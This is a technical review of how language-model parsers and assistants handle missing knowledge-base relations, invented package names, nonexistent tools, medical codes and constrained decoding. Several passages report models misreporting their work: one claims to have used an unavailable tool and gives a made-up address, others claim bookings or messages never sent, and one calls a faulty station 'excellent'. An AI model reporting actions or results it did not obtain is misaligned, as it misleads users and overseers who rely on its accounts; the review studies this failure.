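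ReTraCk did better because it returned an empty logical form when it had none that would run, which Patidar and colleagues interpreted as declining to answer. In the same position, RnG-KBQA returned its top-ranked candidate or a logical form from the most similar training question. TIARA could also return an empty form, but only if its ranker had found no candidates either, which rarely happened. ReTraCk was the weakest of the three on answerable questions, so its lead here comes more from this accidental way of declining than from any better understanding of the questions.

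With both adaptations, TIARA reached 69.8% on unanswerable questions, the best of the three. However, its lead comes from questions with missing facts. RnG-KBQA was ahead by 8 points on questions with missing relations and by 6.5 points on those with missing types.

### The price on answerable questions

The two adaptations together lowered TIARA's score on answerable questions by 5.2 points, because it now declined some that it could have answered. They are clearly worthwhile on this test set, where a third of the questions are unanswerable, because they gained about 2,040 correct responses and lost about 350 correct queries. If each mistake counts the same, the two effects cancel out when about 8% of questions are unanswerable, and below that share the adapted parser makes more mistakes than the original.

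The losses are also largest on questions with at least one unseen symbol, where TIARA fell from 73.9% to 64.2%, and RnG-KBQA and ReTraCk lost about as much. On answerable questions much like those in the training data, TIARA fell only from 86.8% to 84.2%, and on new combinations of familiar symbols it fell from 65.9% to 62.8%. To a parser, a valid relation that was absent from its training data looks rather like one that is missing from the knowledge base. Training it to decline when a relation is missing therefore also makes it less likely to use new ones, so this adaptation is a poor choice for anyone who regularly adds relations to a knowledge base.

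### Cricket tournaments, power plugs and football leagues

The parsers made different errors when a relation was missing. In one case, the deletions had removed cricket_tournament_event.tournament, which links a cricket event to its tournament, and RnG-KBQA wrote cricket_tournament_event.championship instead. Freebase has no such relation, but the name follows its naming conventions, and "championship" is a reasonable synonym for "tournament". RnG-KBQA generates its output with T5, which writes names piece by piece, and nothing in the parser stopped T5 from joining valid pieces into a new name.

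ReTraCk and TIARA could not invent a symbol because their decoders allowed only existing names, so they substituted known ones. For a question about which AC power plug standard can handle more than 50 Hz, ReTraCk replaced the deleted relation for mains frequency with power_plug_standard.rated_voltage. If the rest of the query stayed the same, it would select plugs rated above 50 volts, which include practically every mains plug in the world. The output would be a list of real plug standards, so a user who didn't know the subject would have no reason to doubt it.

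The football question that returned 152 leagues instead of seven was also a case of substitution. It asked which leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League, a regional competition in Scotland, and the parser replaced the missing relation with sports_league.sport. One of the 152, the Scottish Premier League, was among the correct seven.

That overlap affects the lenient score, which also gives credit for the answer the complete knowledge base would have returned. A substituted relation is usually a relative of the missing one, so its results often include some of the right answers or are a subset of them. On unanswerable questions, lenient scores were about 5 to 7 points higher than regular ones for parsers trained only on answerable questions, and 2 to 4 points higher for parsers trained on both kinds. Patidar and colleagues found that substitutions were often the reason.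 In the football question, the substitute returned 152 leagues, including only one of the seven wanted, so its lenient score is about 1%. A closer substitute could score far higher while still answering a different question.

### Questions that mix familiar and missing symbols

Patidar and colleagues divided the questions whose missing symbol did not appear in any unanswerable training question into two groups. In the first, the ideal logical form contains nothing that appears in answerable training questions. In the second, it combines the missing symbol with familiar ones. For example, one ideal query needs the relations "writes" and "published at", which appear in an answerable training question, and "works at" and "located in", which are missing.

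All three parsers did worse on the mixed questions than on the wholly unfamiliar ones, even though the mixed questions contain some familiar symbols. RnG-KBQA with both adaptations recognised 86.7% of the wholly unfamiliar questions and 71.0% of the mixed ones. Without the threshold, the figures were 75.9% and 40.0%. TIARA without the threshold recognised only 20.0% of the mixed questions.

Patidar and colleagues' explanation is that a mixed question resembles many that the parser has learned to answer, while a wholly unfamiliar one resembles none. The familiar relations in a mixed question also give the parser most of a plausible query, leaving only one slot to fill. The score for the whole query may then stay high even if what fills that slot is a poor fit.

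Unfortunately, mixed questions are also more common than wholly unfamiliar ones, by about three to one among the test questions with missing types or relations. Domain-adjacent requests are mixed too. For example, a passenger who asks about an arrival gate names a flight and a city that the system already covers.

### The right "no answer" from the wrong query

When trained only on answerable questions, TIARA scored 0.0% by exact match on questions with missing relations, but 56.9% when scored on its answers. The correct response to these questions is no answer, so the 56.9% comes from wrong queries that happened to return nothing. Judged by its answers alone, the parser would seem to recognise more than half of these gaps, although it recognised none.

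Models can make the reverse mistake when a fact is missing. ReTraCk, trained on both kinds of question, gave the correct "no answer" for 71.7% of questions with a missing fact but wrote the correct query for only 10.8%. Its decoder needs a path through the data to build a query, and a missing fact often removes that path, so ReTraCk declines as if a relation were missing. The threshold also made TIARA do this more often. Its exact match on missing facts fell from 63.7% to 53.4%, while its answer score rose slightly.

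A parser's error does no immediate harm to a user who sees only "no answer", but it can cause problems later. If someone adds more facts, a substituted query that used to return nothing may start returning wrong answers. A parser that wrongly reports a missing relation may lead an engineer to extend an ontology that needed only one more fact.

### What later language models do

These three parsers date from 2021 and 2022, and their language models are tiny by current standards. Larger models have not removed the problem. *KBQA-R1* (2025) still lists writing queries without checking that the schema elements exist among two typical failings of parsers based on large language models. Like RnG-KBQA, the LLaMA-based parser with its ranked fallback has no way to decline.

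Sawhney and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 250 answerable and 250 unanswerable questions from GrailQAbility, and on the same number of each from GraphQAbility, a second set they built over the same reduced Freebase. In the simplest version, the prompt allowed GPT-4 to reply that no query was possible and included examples of unanswerable questions. On questions with a missing symbol, GPT-4 gave the right output for 30.9% in the first set and 19.0% in the second. Its answers scored 80.6% and 82.6% on the same questions, so most of its wrong queries returned nothing, as TIARA's had.

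That result probably understates what GPT-4 could do, because the prompt told it to write a query whenever it was unsure. Sawhney and colleagues chose this instruction because their full system checks and revises the queries afterwards. The full system scored 70.9% and 75.6%, about the same as RetinaQA, a parser designed for unanswerable questions. They also removed the checks one at a time on a sample of 50 unanswerable questions, including some with missing facts. The score stayed at 62% without the check for syntax errors, but fell to 44% without the check for conflicts with the knowledge base, such as made-up relations. It fell to 10% without the check that translates the query back into English and compares it with the question. The sample is small, but the results suggest that most of the errors were valid queries with the wrong meaning.

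The best evidence on current models comes from text-to-SQL. Lin and colleagues gave 16 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,800 sound questions and 1,800 flawed versions of them. The default prompt contained the schema and the question and asked for SQL, but the output format let a model leave the SQL blank and give a reason. Premise 2 of the argument was therefore false for every model, yet they mostly wrote a query anyway. They recognised 31.9% of the flaws on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49.2%. Giving a model a way to decline therefore does not prevent errors on gaps, although an error is guaranteed without one.

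Newer models recognise more of the flaws without being warned. The share rose from 28.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% with Opus 5.5, and from 26.1% with GPT-5.4 to 41.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures cover ambiguous and contradictory questions as well as missing columns.

In a second version of the prompt, Lin and colleagues warned the models that the question might contain errors, told them to assess its validity first, and gave them a field for the verdict. Average recognition rose to 67.2%. Two of the nine kinds of flaw correspond closely to ontology gaps. With this prompt, the models recognised 92.3% of the questions that asked for something the schema plainly lacked, such as an actor's email address when the actor table has no email column. They recognised only 58.6% of the gaps created by leaving the question unchanged and withholding 30% of the schema it needed.

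Lin and colleagues conclude that the models notice open conflicts more readily than absent information. That may well be right, but the researchers also checked one set of questions more carefully than the other. Reviewers examined each email-type question and rejected many. The questions with withheld schema did not go through this review, so a few may still have had a valid query, as in Sawhney and colleagues' benchmark. The databases are also public, so a model could conceivably have written a withheld column name from memory.

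The warning had a drawback similar to the one in GrailQAbility. The share of sound questions for which the models wrote SQL fell from 98.8% to 90.3%, and to 52.3% when the prompt stated outright that the question was flawed. The drop varied greatly between models. With the milder warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from recognising 27.2% of the flaws to 70.6% and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised 89.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for fewer than half of the sound questions.

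Sullutrone and colleagues went further and told models in their prompts that they could respond with SQL, a clarifying question, or an explanation of why the database cannot answer. With these prompts, ten models, mostly open models with 7 to 125 billion parameters, gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in the *BIRD*-based set. Some of those questions were off-topic or needed outside knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure ontology gaps alone. Still, it suggests that much of the failure under a default prompt occurs because models take a request for SQL as an instruction to produce some.

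Lin and colleagues also classified what the models did in a sample of 8,000 failures, which excluded the withheld-schema cases. In 72.6% of them, the model supplied an interpretation, value or stand-in that neither the question nor the schema supported. The share was 76.3% where the schema lacked what the question asked for, and 89.2% where the question used a concept that no column defined. Models dropped a requirement without replacing it in only 0.9% of the failures. The classification doesn't separate valid names from made-up ones, so it doesn't directly show how many failures were substitutions and how many were inventions.

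One of their examples shows that models can treat the same gap differently. The question is how many serious allergies a patient has, but the table records allergies without their severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for "serious" or "severe" and called the question answerable. ChatGLM-5.1 responded that the table had no severity field and wrote no query. GPT-5.4 also noted the missing field, but then counted all the patient's allergies as the "closest interpretation". A user who read its accurate explanation would know what the number meant, but software that runs the SQL and displays only the result would present the total number of allergies as the number of serious ones.

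## Invented names in code, tool calls and coded data

Language models also invent names outside question answering, much as RnG-KBQA made up a "championship" relation for cricket events. They recommend software packages that nobody has published, call tools that their system does not have, and write medical codes that appear in no codebook. Each of these tasks has a fixed list of valid names, and an invented name usually looks enough like the real ones to pass for one.

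### Why invented names look right

People who maintain a large inventory name its entries by convention, and a model that reads thousands of these names also learns the convention. This helps it write a rare name correctly after seeing it only a few times, but the convention also allows names that nobody has used. The model writes real and unused names by the same process, without looking them up, so the wording of a name does not show whether it is real.

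Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that all five models he tested made up the same four @ember packages. Many packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, have names of the form "@organisation/package". Ember, a framework for building websites, uses the same form for its internal modules, so correct Ember code mentions "@ember/service". Models extend the pattern and tell users to install a package of that name, although Ember ships the module only inside its main package. Churilov suggests that tutorials that call a package by an informal name can have a similar effect, because competing companies train on much the same web pages. Both explanations would account for models from different companies making up identical names, but he did not test them.

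Models also invent package names by borrowing them from other languages or systems. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that about 9% of the Python packages its models invented were real JavaScript packages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that models often invent a crate (a package in the Rust programming language) called "winuser", a name from the Windows programming interface. Other invented crate names are real ones without their hyphens, such as "genericarray" for "generic-array".

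An invented package name is often the model's best guess rather than a random slip, so the same name can come back when the prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. They also restricted the models to more probable tokens, which should remove random slips, but the share of invented names rose slightly.

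### A wrong name is weak evidence of a gap

Models sometimes invent a package name even when a suitable package exists. Spracklen and colleagues wrote half of their prompts by having a model turn descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks, so a suitable package certainly existed for each of those tasks. When Churilov reused the prompts in 2026, the models invented names more often on these tasks (about 5% of the packages they mentioned) than on questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow (2 to 3%). Most of the invented names on the description-based tasks were therefore probably wrong names for existing packages.

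A program can also often do without a package, because the model can write the missing function itself. A parser that lacks a relation for cricket tournaments has no comparable way to make one. An invented package is therefore even weaker evidence of a gap than an invented relation is.

Sometimes a name counted as invented is correct. Python code that reads YAML files contains the line "import yaml", but the package to install is called PyYAML. A checker that looks for a package called "yaml" will report an invention in correct code. Churilov made this mistake in the first versions of his paper and corrected it in November 2026. Of the 121 Python names that all five models had seemed to invent, 26 came only from correct import statements. Together with some smaller corrections, the change lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

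Modules that come with the language can also inflate the count of invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python and found that 24.7% of the packages they named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if Python's built-in modules had been counted as missing packages.

Zheng and colleagues report that 22% of the crates in Rust code written by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, did not exist. But 45% of the invented crate names they collected were names of real parts of Rust, mostly from its standard library, that the models had referred to as if they were separate crates. Without them the rate would be roughly 12%. Even that may be too high, because the extraction method treats whatever stands before a double colon as a crate, and correct Rust code also puts imported type names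 such as "Duration" there.

### Software packages

The study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is still the largest. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then checked the names against the full lists of the Python and JavaScript package registries. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were on neither list. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 21.7% for open models, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these each came from only one model.

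Churilov ran the same prompts through five newer models in April 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented package. Churilov collected names somewhat differently from the earlier study, taking them from install commands and import statements without questioning the models afterwards. With that reservation, the leading open models have caught up with the commercial ones, but the lowest rate of invented packages has hardly changed in two years. Small models still do far worse. In the Python study with the 24.7% average, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the package names it produced.

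None of the five models Churilov tested is among the strongest available now, and none could search the registry during the tests. A coding agent that runs its own install command gets an error if the package doesn't exist and can try something else, so fewer invented names should reach the user than these figures imply.

In 2024 the models invented package names more often for JavaScript than for Python (21.3% against 15.8%), but in 2026 every model invented them more often for Python. Churilov guesses that the newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming style, whereas Python package names mix hyphens, underscores and dots and often differ from the module's name. The change fits the explanation from naming conventions, because a looser convention leaves more plausible names unused.

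An invented name's resemblance to a real one is less informative than it sounds, because large registries contain so many names that almost any short name is close to one of them. PyPI, the Python registry, has some 857,000 names, and npm has about 4.2 million. In Rust, 86% of the invented names were within five edits of a real crate, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. For the Python names of 2024, the figure was about half. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 81 are within two edits of a real package, so he counts only the 54 within one edit.

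A single request to the registry shows whether a package exists, but the result can change. Attackers can register an invented name and put malicious code behind it, and the lookup then succeeds. Churilov found that somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, at least one of them with malware.

### Tool calls

A language model that can use tools normally gets a short list of them in its prompt, with each tool's name and arguments. The assistant for financial advisers in *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), for example, has 20 tools. The model does not need to remember which tools exist, but it still sometimes calls one that is not on the list.

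*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests, built around 296 tools, of whether a model admits that it lacks the tool it needs. In the first, the user asks the model to use a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the second, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the model's only tool cannot meet it. Another language model judges the responses.

In one example from the first test, the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with the get_restaurant_address tool. The model wrote that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

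Yin and colleagues compared ordinary versions of eight models with versions that reason at length before responding. The table shows the percentage of responses that failed each test.

| Model | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, ordinary | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
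| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in all sixteen comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the difference between 4.1% and 5.4% is only four responses (12 versus 16).

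These percentages are not rates of invented names. In the first test the user supplies the name, so the model's mistake is to accept it and make up a result. The judge also had to fail any response that answered the question directly, whether or not it mentioned a tool. In the second test a model fails if it either makes up a suitable tool or uses the irrelevant one, so the figure combines invention and substitution. Every ordinary model did worse when given an irrelevant tool, much as GrailQAbility's parsers did worse when part of the query was familiar. But the questions in the two tests are also worded differently, which may explain part of the difference.

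*The Reasoning Trap* claims more broadly that training a model to reason causes the failure. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required combining several tools. One copy had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly. When tested with no tools available, the direct copy failed 41.4% of the time, up from 34.8% before training, and the reasoning copy failed 90.2% of the time. When given an irrelevant tool, the reasoning copy failed every time. Its ability to follow instructions barely changed, and it got better at using tools that did exist. Training on school mathematics problems, without any tools, also raised the failure rates on both tests.

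The mathematics result is the most persuasive because a habit of calling tools can't explain it. It still doesn't establish that reasoning itself is the cause, for two reasons. First, the reasoning copy learned far more from its training than the direct copy did (its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct copy's rose to 0.28), so the two differ in more than reasoning. Second, every training task had a solution, in both the mathematics and tool experiments, so neither copy ever earned a reward for declining. Similarly, parsers trained on KQA Pro never saw a question without a logical form. Stronger reasoning may just make a model better at finding some way to respond when its training has taught it that one always exists.

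The tested models are also all open models from 2025 or earlier. In the text-to-SQL tests by Lin and colleagues, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI recognised more flawed questions than their predecessors, even though they have presumably had more training in reasoning. The effect therefore doesn't seem inevitable.

The habit was hard to remove afterwards. Yin and colleagues told the trained model not to use any tool it had not been given, but its failure rate without tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, including cases where the right tool was available, lowered the rate to 55.8%. This was still above the original rate, and the model's score on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

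### When a tool call fails

Liu's financial assistant had more success with a simpler problem. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system returns an error message listing the valid tools so that the model can try again. About 5% of the examples in its first round of training show a model making this mistake and recovering. The later reinforcement learning gives a run no credit for correctness if it contains an invented tool name, however good the arguments are. Together with a list of the tools in every prompt, these measures cut invented tool calls from about 8% to under 1%. Liu doesn't report the effect of the error message alone. A list of valid tools helps a model that has misnamed one, but if none of them fits, the model may pick the nearest, as it may with the list of admissible columns in *Post-SQLFix*.

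Coding agents get such feedback constantly because they work by running commands and reading the results. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of one such agent on real software problems and found at least one "hallucinated" tool call in 1,931 of them (44%). Its very broad definition covers any call that rests on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that a file exists, a module contains a certain function, or an editing command accepts a certain argument. Wrong file paths and folders account for 43% of the cases, and wrong Python modules or functions for 42%. Only 13% involve calling the tools themselves incorrectly, and those occurred in 101 runs, about 2% of all runs.

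The error rate is also lower when counted by call instead of by run, with 8% of calls (9,595 of 120,801) faulty. The sample also contains four times as many failed runs as successful ones, and 47% of failed runs had at least one of these errors, against 32% of successful runs.

Many of the errors were near misses. One agent tried to import "env" from a module that contains "Env", and another wrote "textual.src" where the folder was "src/textual". In 70% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues could trace, the agent later carried out its intended command, after a median of three more steps, so what it needed usually existed already or was something it could install. In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command, and the run eventually failed.

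Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks such assumptions before a call runs. It takes about 1.5 milliseconds per call, and agents that received its warnings corrected more than 95% of the faulty calls. On 79 tasks it reduced running time by 16% but did not change how many tasks the agent solved. The agent would have noticed most of the errors it caught anyway, a few steps later.

### Claims about tools that nobody called

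An invented tool produces an error message only if the model tries to call it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) covers what a model tells the user after its tools have run. Its "missing tool" category is for responses that mention an action or ability that no available tool can supply, such as an offer to book a table or a claim to have sent a message. In one example, the user wants a colour converted from CMYK, a print format, to RGB, a screen format. The model gives the right values, then says it can also retrieve information about tasks in the user's organisation, although it has no tool for that.

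Most of the examples in *ToolHACE* are artificial. A language model added a sentence about a missing tool to a correct response. At first, 99% of these sentences began "Would you like", so Ivanov and colleagues reworded them to stop detectors from relying on the phrase. They also collected 9,163 natural responses from four small open models. Other models judged 2,155 of these to contain an error, and 23.3% of the errors (about 5% of all the responses) involved a missing tool.

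A false claim to have made a reservation can harm the user much more than an empty offer to make one. The user discovers that the offer is empty as soon as they accept it, but may not discover that the claim is false until they arrive at the restaurant. A program that checks tool names won't catch the false claim, because there was no call to check.

### Medical codes

Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses and treatments as codes from official lists, the best known of which is the International Classification of Diseases. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, has more than 14,000 codes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* gives a count of over 74,260, which evidently includes the longer American version. The first characters of an ICD-10 code stand for a general condition and the later ones for details. A model that knows the general condition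 can therefore complete the code by pattern, producing the right code, a valid code for a different form of the condition, or a code that does not exist.

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best. According to *AI integration in nephrology*, it produced the exact code for 45.9% of descriptions from ICD-9, 33.9% from its successor, ICD-10, and 49.8% from a list of medical procedures. Llama 2 scored below 3% on all three lists. Many of the wrong codes stood for something similar or more general, and some did not exist. The models did better on short and frequently used codes, as one would expect if they had memorized the common entries and guessed the rest. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, cautioned that the task was artificial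 and that performance in real use could be worse.

Later work suggests that much of the problem came from these models working from memory. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 search phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. The codes came from ICPC-2, a classification of about 1,300 categories for family doctors. A search engine first retrieved likely entries, and the model then chose one code or left the answer blank. Most models returned valid codes in the expected format.

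That leaves valid codes with the wrong meaning. de Almeida and colleagues score the models by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of right codes, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of blanks where the search results contained a right code. On the phrases for which the search engine had found a right code, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.892, the best result of all. Every such phrase counts once, as right, wrong or blank, so the share of right answers is F1 / (2 − F1), or about 80%. Even with the right code in front of it, the best model missed it about one time in five.

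ICPC-2 has four codes for chest pain: K01 for pain from the heart, L04 for pain from the muscles, R01 for pain from breathing, and A11 for pain of unknown origin. Software that checks codes against the list will accept any of them for any patient, even if the code is wrong for that patient.

A mistaken code is more likely to be another valid code when the code list is small and densely filled. An ICPC-2 code is a letter and two digits, which allows 2,600 combinations, and about half of them are in use. A model that gets one character wrong therefore has a fair chance of producing another valid code, as with Wikidata's neighbouring codes for the dates of birth and death. With package names, nearly all possible strings are unused, so a random slip usually produces a name that doesn't exist.

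Medical classifications include broad, less precise categories such as "unspecified" to limit gaps. Even so, ICD-10 had no code for Covid-19 until 2020, when it gained U07.1. Before that, a coder who had to enter something could only choose a code for a different or broader illness.

Human coders also make mistakes of this kind. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites reported error rates of up to 20%, and de Almeida and colleagues cite a test of 23 clinicians in which only about half of the codes were appropriate. Such mistakes can affect national statistics. Reported pneumonia admissions and deaths in hospital fell sharply between 2003 and 2009, and de Almeida and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the fall to changes in coding.

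### How the three domains compare

The measured rates cannot be compared directly because they have different denominators: packages mentioned, responses to a test, or codes requested. The domains differ more clearly in what looking up a name or code can establish.

| | Software packages | Tool calls | Medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | About 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm; anyone can add one | Often a few dozen or fewer, listed in the prompt | About 1,300 in ICPC-2; from 14,000 to over 74,000 in versions of ICD-10 |
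| Measured rate | 3.6–5.0% of packages mentioned by five 2026 models do not exist (Churilov) | Invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% in one financial assistant (Liu) | GPT-4 missed the exact code for 50–66% of descriptions (Soroush and colleagues); this includes valid codes |
| Ease of lookup | One request, but the registry changes and import names can mislead | Immediate for a call; impossible for a claim in prose | Immediate for validity; the right meaning requires the patient's record |
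| Usual harm of a name that does not exist | Failed installation, or malware if someone has registered the name | A few wasted steps, or a made-up result | A rejected record |
| Usual harm of a valid name with the wrong meaning | The wrong software in a program | The wrong action | A false entry in records and statistics |

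## Does restricting the output to valid symbols solve the problem?

Constrained decoding can stop a model from writing names that don't exist, so no query over Freebase can contain the made-up "championship" relation. This removes invention and misnaming, but it can't supply a relation that the inventory lacks. If a question has an ontology gap and the model must still write a query, it can only substitute an existing symbol, as ReTraCk and TIARA showed.

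### How the mask works

A language model generates text in a loop. At each step it computes a probability for every piece in its token vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe how constrained decoding changes the loop:

1. A checking program takes the text so far and tries each token as the next piece.
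2. It marks a token with 1 if the result could still grow into a valid output, and with 0 if not. These marks form the mask.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero.
4. It divides the other probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks the next token from those.

The check has to consider how the text could continue. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task of writing a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the decoder blocks a plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the text could still become "1+221". The check is simpler for relation names, since a token passes if it continues at least one name in the inventory.

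*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p(w) over all the tokens w in A. Z is therefore the share of its probability that the model had given to allowed tokens. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states plainly that such a guarantee covers what the decoder can emit and does not extend to whether the output means the right thing.

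### A crime rate that becomes a population

Suppose someone asks for the crime rate of France, and the only relations that could fill the slot are "population" and "area". The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and each name counts as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Name | In the inventory? | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| crime_rate | No | 0.70 | 0 |
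| population | Yes | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| area | Yes | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Other invalid names | No | 0.10 | 0 |

The valid names have a total probability of 0.20, so Z is 0.20, and the probability of "population" rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Without the mask, a decoder that always takes the most probable name writes "crime_rate", and the query fails. With the mask, it writes "population", and the user gets a figure of about 68 million. If the decoder samples names according to their probabilities, the mask raises the chance of a query that runs but returns a wrong answer from 20% to 100%.

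After the mask, a probability of 0.75 looks like a fairly confident choice. A model that had given "population" 0.75 and "area" 0.25 from the start would have the same figures. The two cases differ only in Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens before the mask, which is 0.20 here and 1 for the other model. The division discards this difference. To preserve a low Z as a warning, a system must record it before applying the mask, which takes almost no work because the model has already computed the probabilities. Counting the allowed tokens would not capture the difference. *Decode-Time Grammars* has a measure that adds up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step, and here it would be 1 whether Z was 0.20 or 1.

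*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constrained decoding consistently lowered the entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, in a system that recommends web services. The paper interprets this as a reduction in uncertainty. In the crime-rate example, however, entropy falls from at least 1.3 bits to 0.8 only because the decoder has removed the options that the model rated highest. The model has learned nothing new, so the lower entropy is no reason to trust the answer more.

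A low Z doesn't prove that there is a gap, either. Suppose the question is how many people live in France, and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to a nonexistent relation called "inhabitants". If the other probabilities stay the same, the mask again raises "population" from 0.15 to 0.75, but this time "population" is correct. Z is 0.20 in both cases, and dividing by it corrects the output when the model has misnamed an existing relation but substitutes a different relation when the one it needs doesn't exist.

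### Names of several tokens

Real names usually take several tokens, and the mask filters them one token at a time. Suppose the small inventory contains only "military rank" and "academic degree", and the model's most probable answer without the mask is "academic rank". The model gives "academic" a probability of 0.80 as the first token and "military" 0.10. Both can begin a valid name, so the mask changes them only slightly, to 0.89 and 0.11. After "academic", the model gives "rank" 0.95 and "degree" 0.02. Only "degree" completes a valid name, so the mask raises its probability to 1, and "academic degree" ends up with a probability of 0.89.

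Comparing whole names gives a different result. The model's own probability for "academic degree" is 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. If it gives "rank" 0.90 after "military", its probability for "military rank" is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, more than five times as high. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the general point that masking each token differs from choosing among the valid outputs by their true probabilities. To choose by those probabilities, the decoder would have to weight each token by the chance that the model then completes a valid output.

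Neither relation indicates whether someone is a full professor. The example shows that the first word of a missing name can determine which wrong relation replaces it. It also shows that a system has to record Z at every token, because Z fell from 0.90 at the first token to 0.02 at the second.

### When the right answer is on the list

Several earlier studies found that models reason worse when they must write in a strict format, and most attributed this to constrained decoding. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the results came from differences in the prompts and output formats those studies compared. They write that if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same, a suitable constraint can only help.

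Their proof is short. Let P(Y) be the model's probability of writing the right answer Y without a constraint. The mask divides by Z at each step, so with a constraint the probability is

P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be lower than P(Y). It is higher whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have written along the way.

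The proof assumes that the constraint permits the right answer, and Nguyen and colleagues say that it can fail otherwise. When the ontology has a gap, the right output is a refusal. A list of valid relations always excludes refusals, so the probability of the right output falls to zero.

The experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems and a letter puzzle. In the puzzle, the model must join the last letters of four names, and the constraint requires exactly four letters. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer, which the constraint corrected to "oyaa". The largest gain from such a constraint was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. Enforcing only the format of its answer had made no difference. The four-letter constraint helps because every correct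 answer to the puzzle has four letters, whereas restricting a model to a list of relations assumes that one of them fits the question, which may be false.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to misnaming. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good", "Favorable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, with the best model dropping from 94.6% to 85.8%. So when a model's first choice of word was blocked, it usually found another with the same meaning, which is encouraging for misnamed relations. But each blocked label had five replacements, so the test didn't cover cases where no allowed word fits.

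### A station called BOND-1

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a language model that answered questions about a simulated aircraft-parts factory. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model wrote a query for the station code "BOND-1", but the real code was S4. The query returned no rows. The model treated the empty result as "no failures recorded" and reported that quality at the station was excellent, although S4 had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

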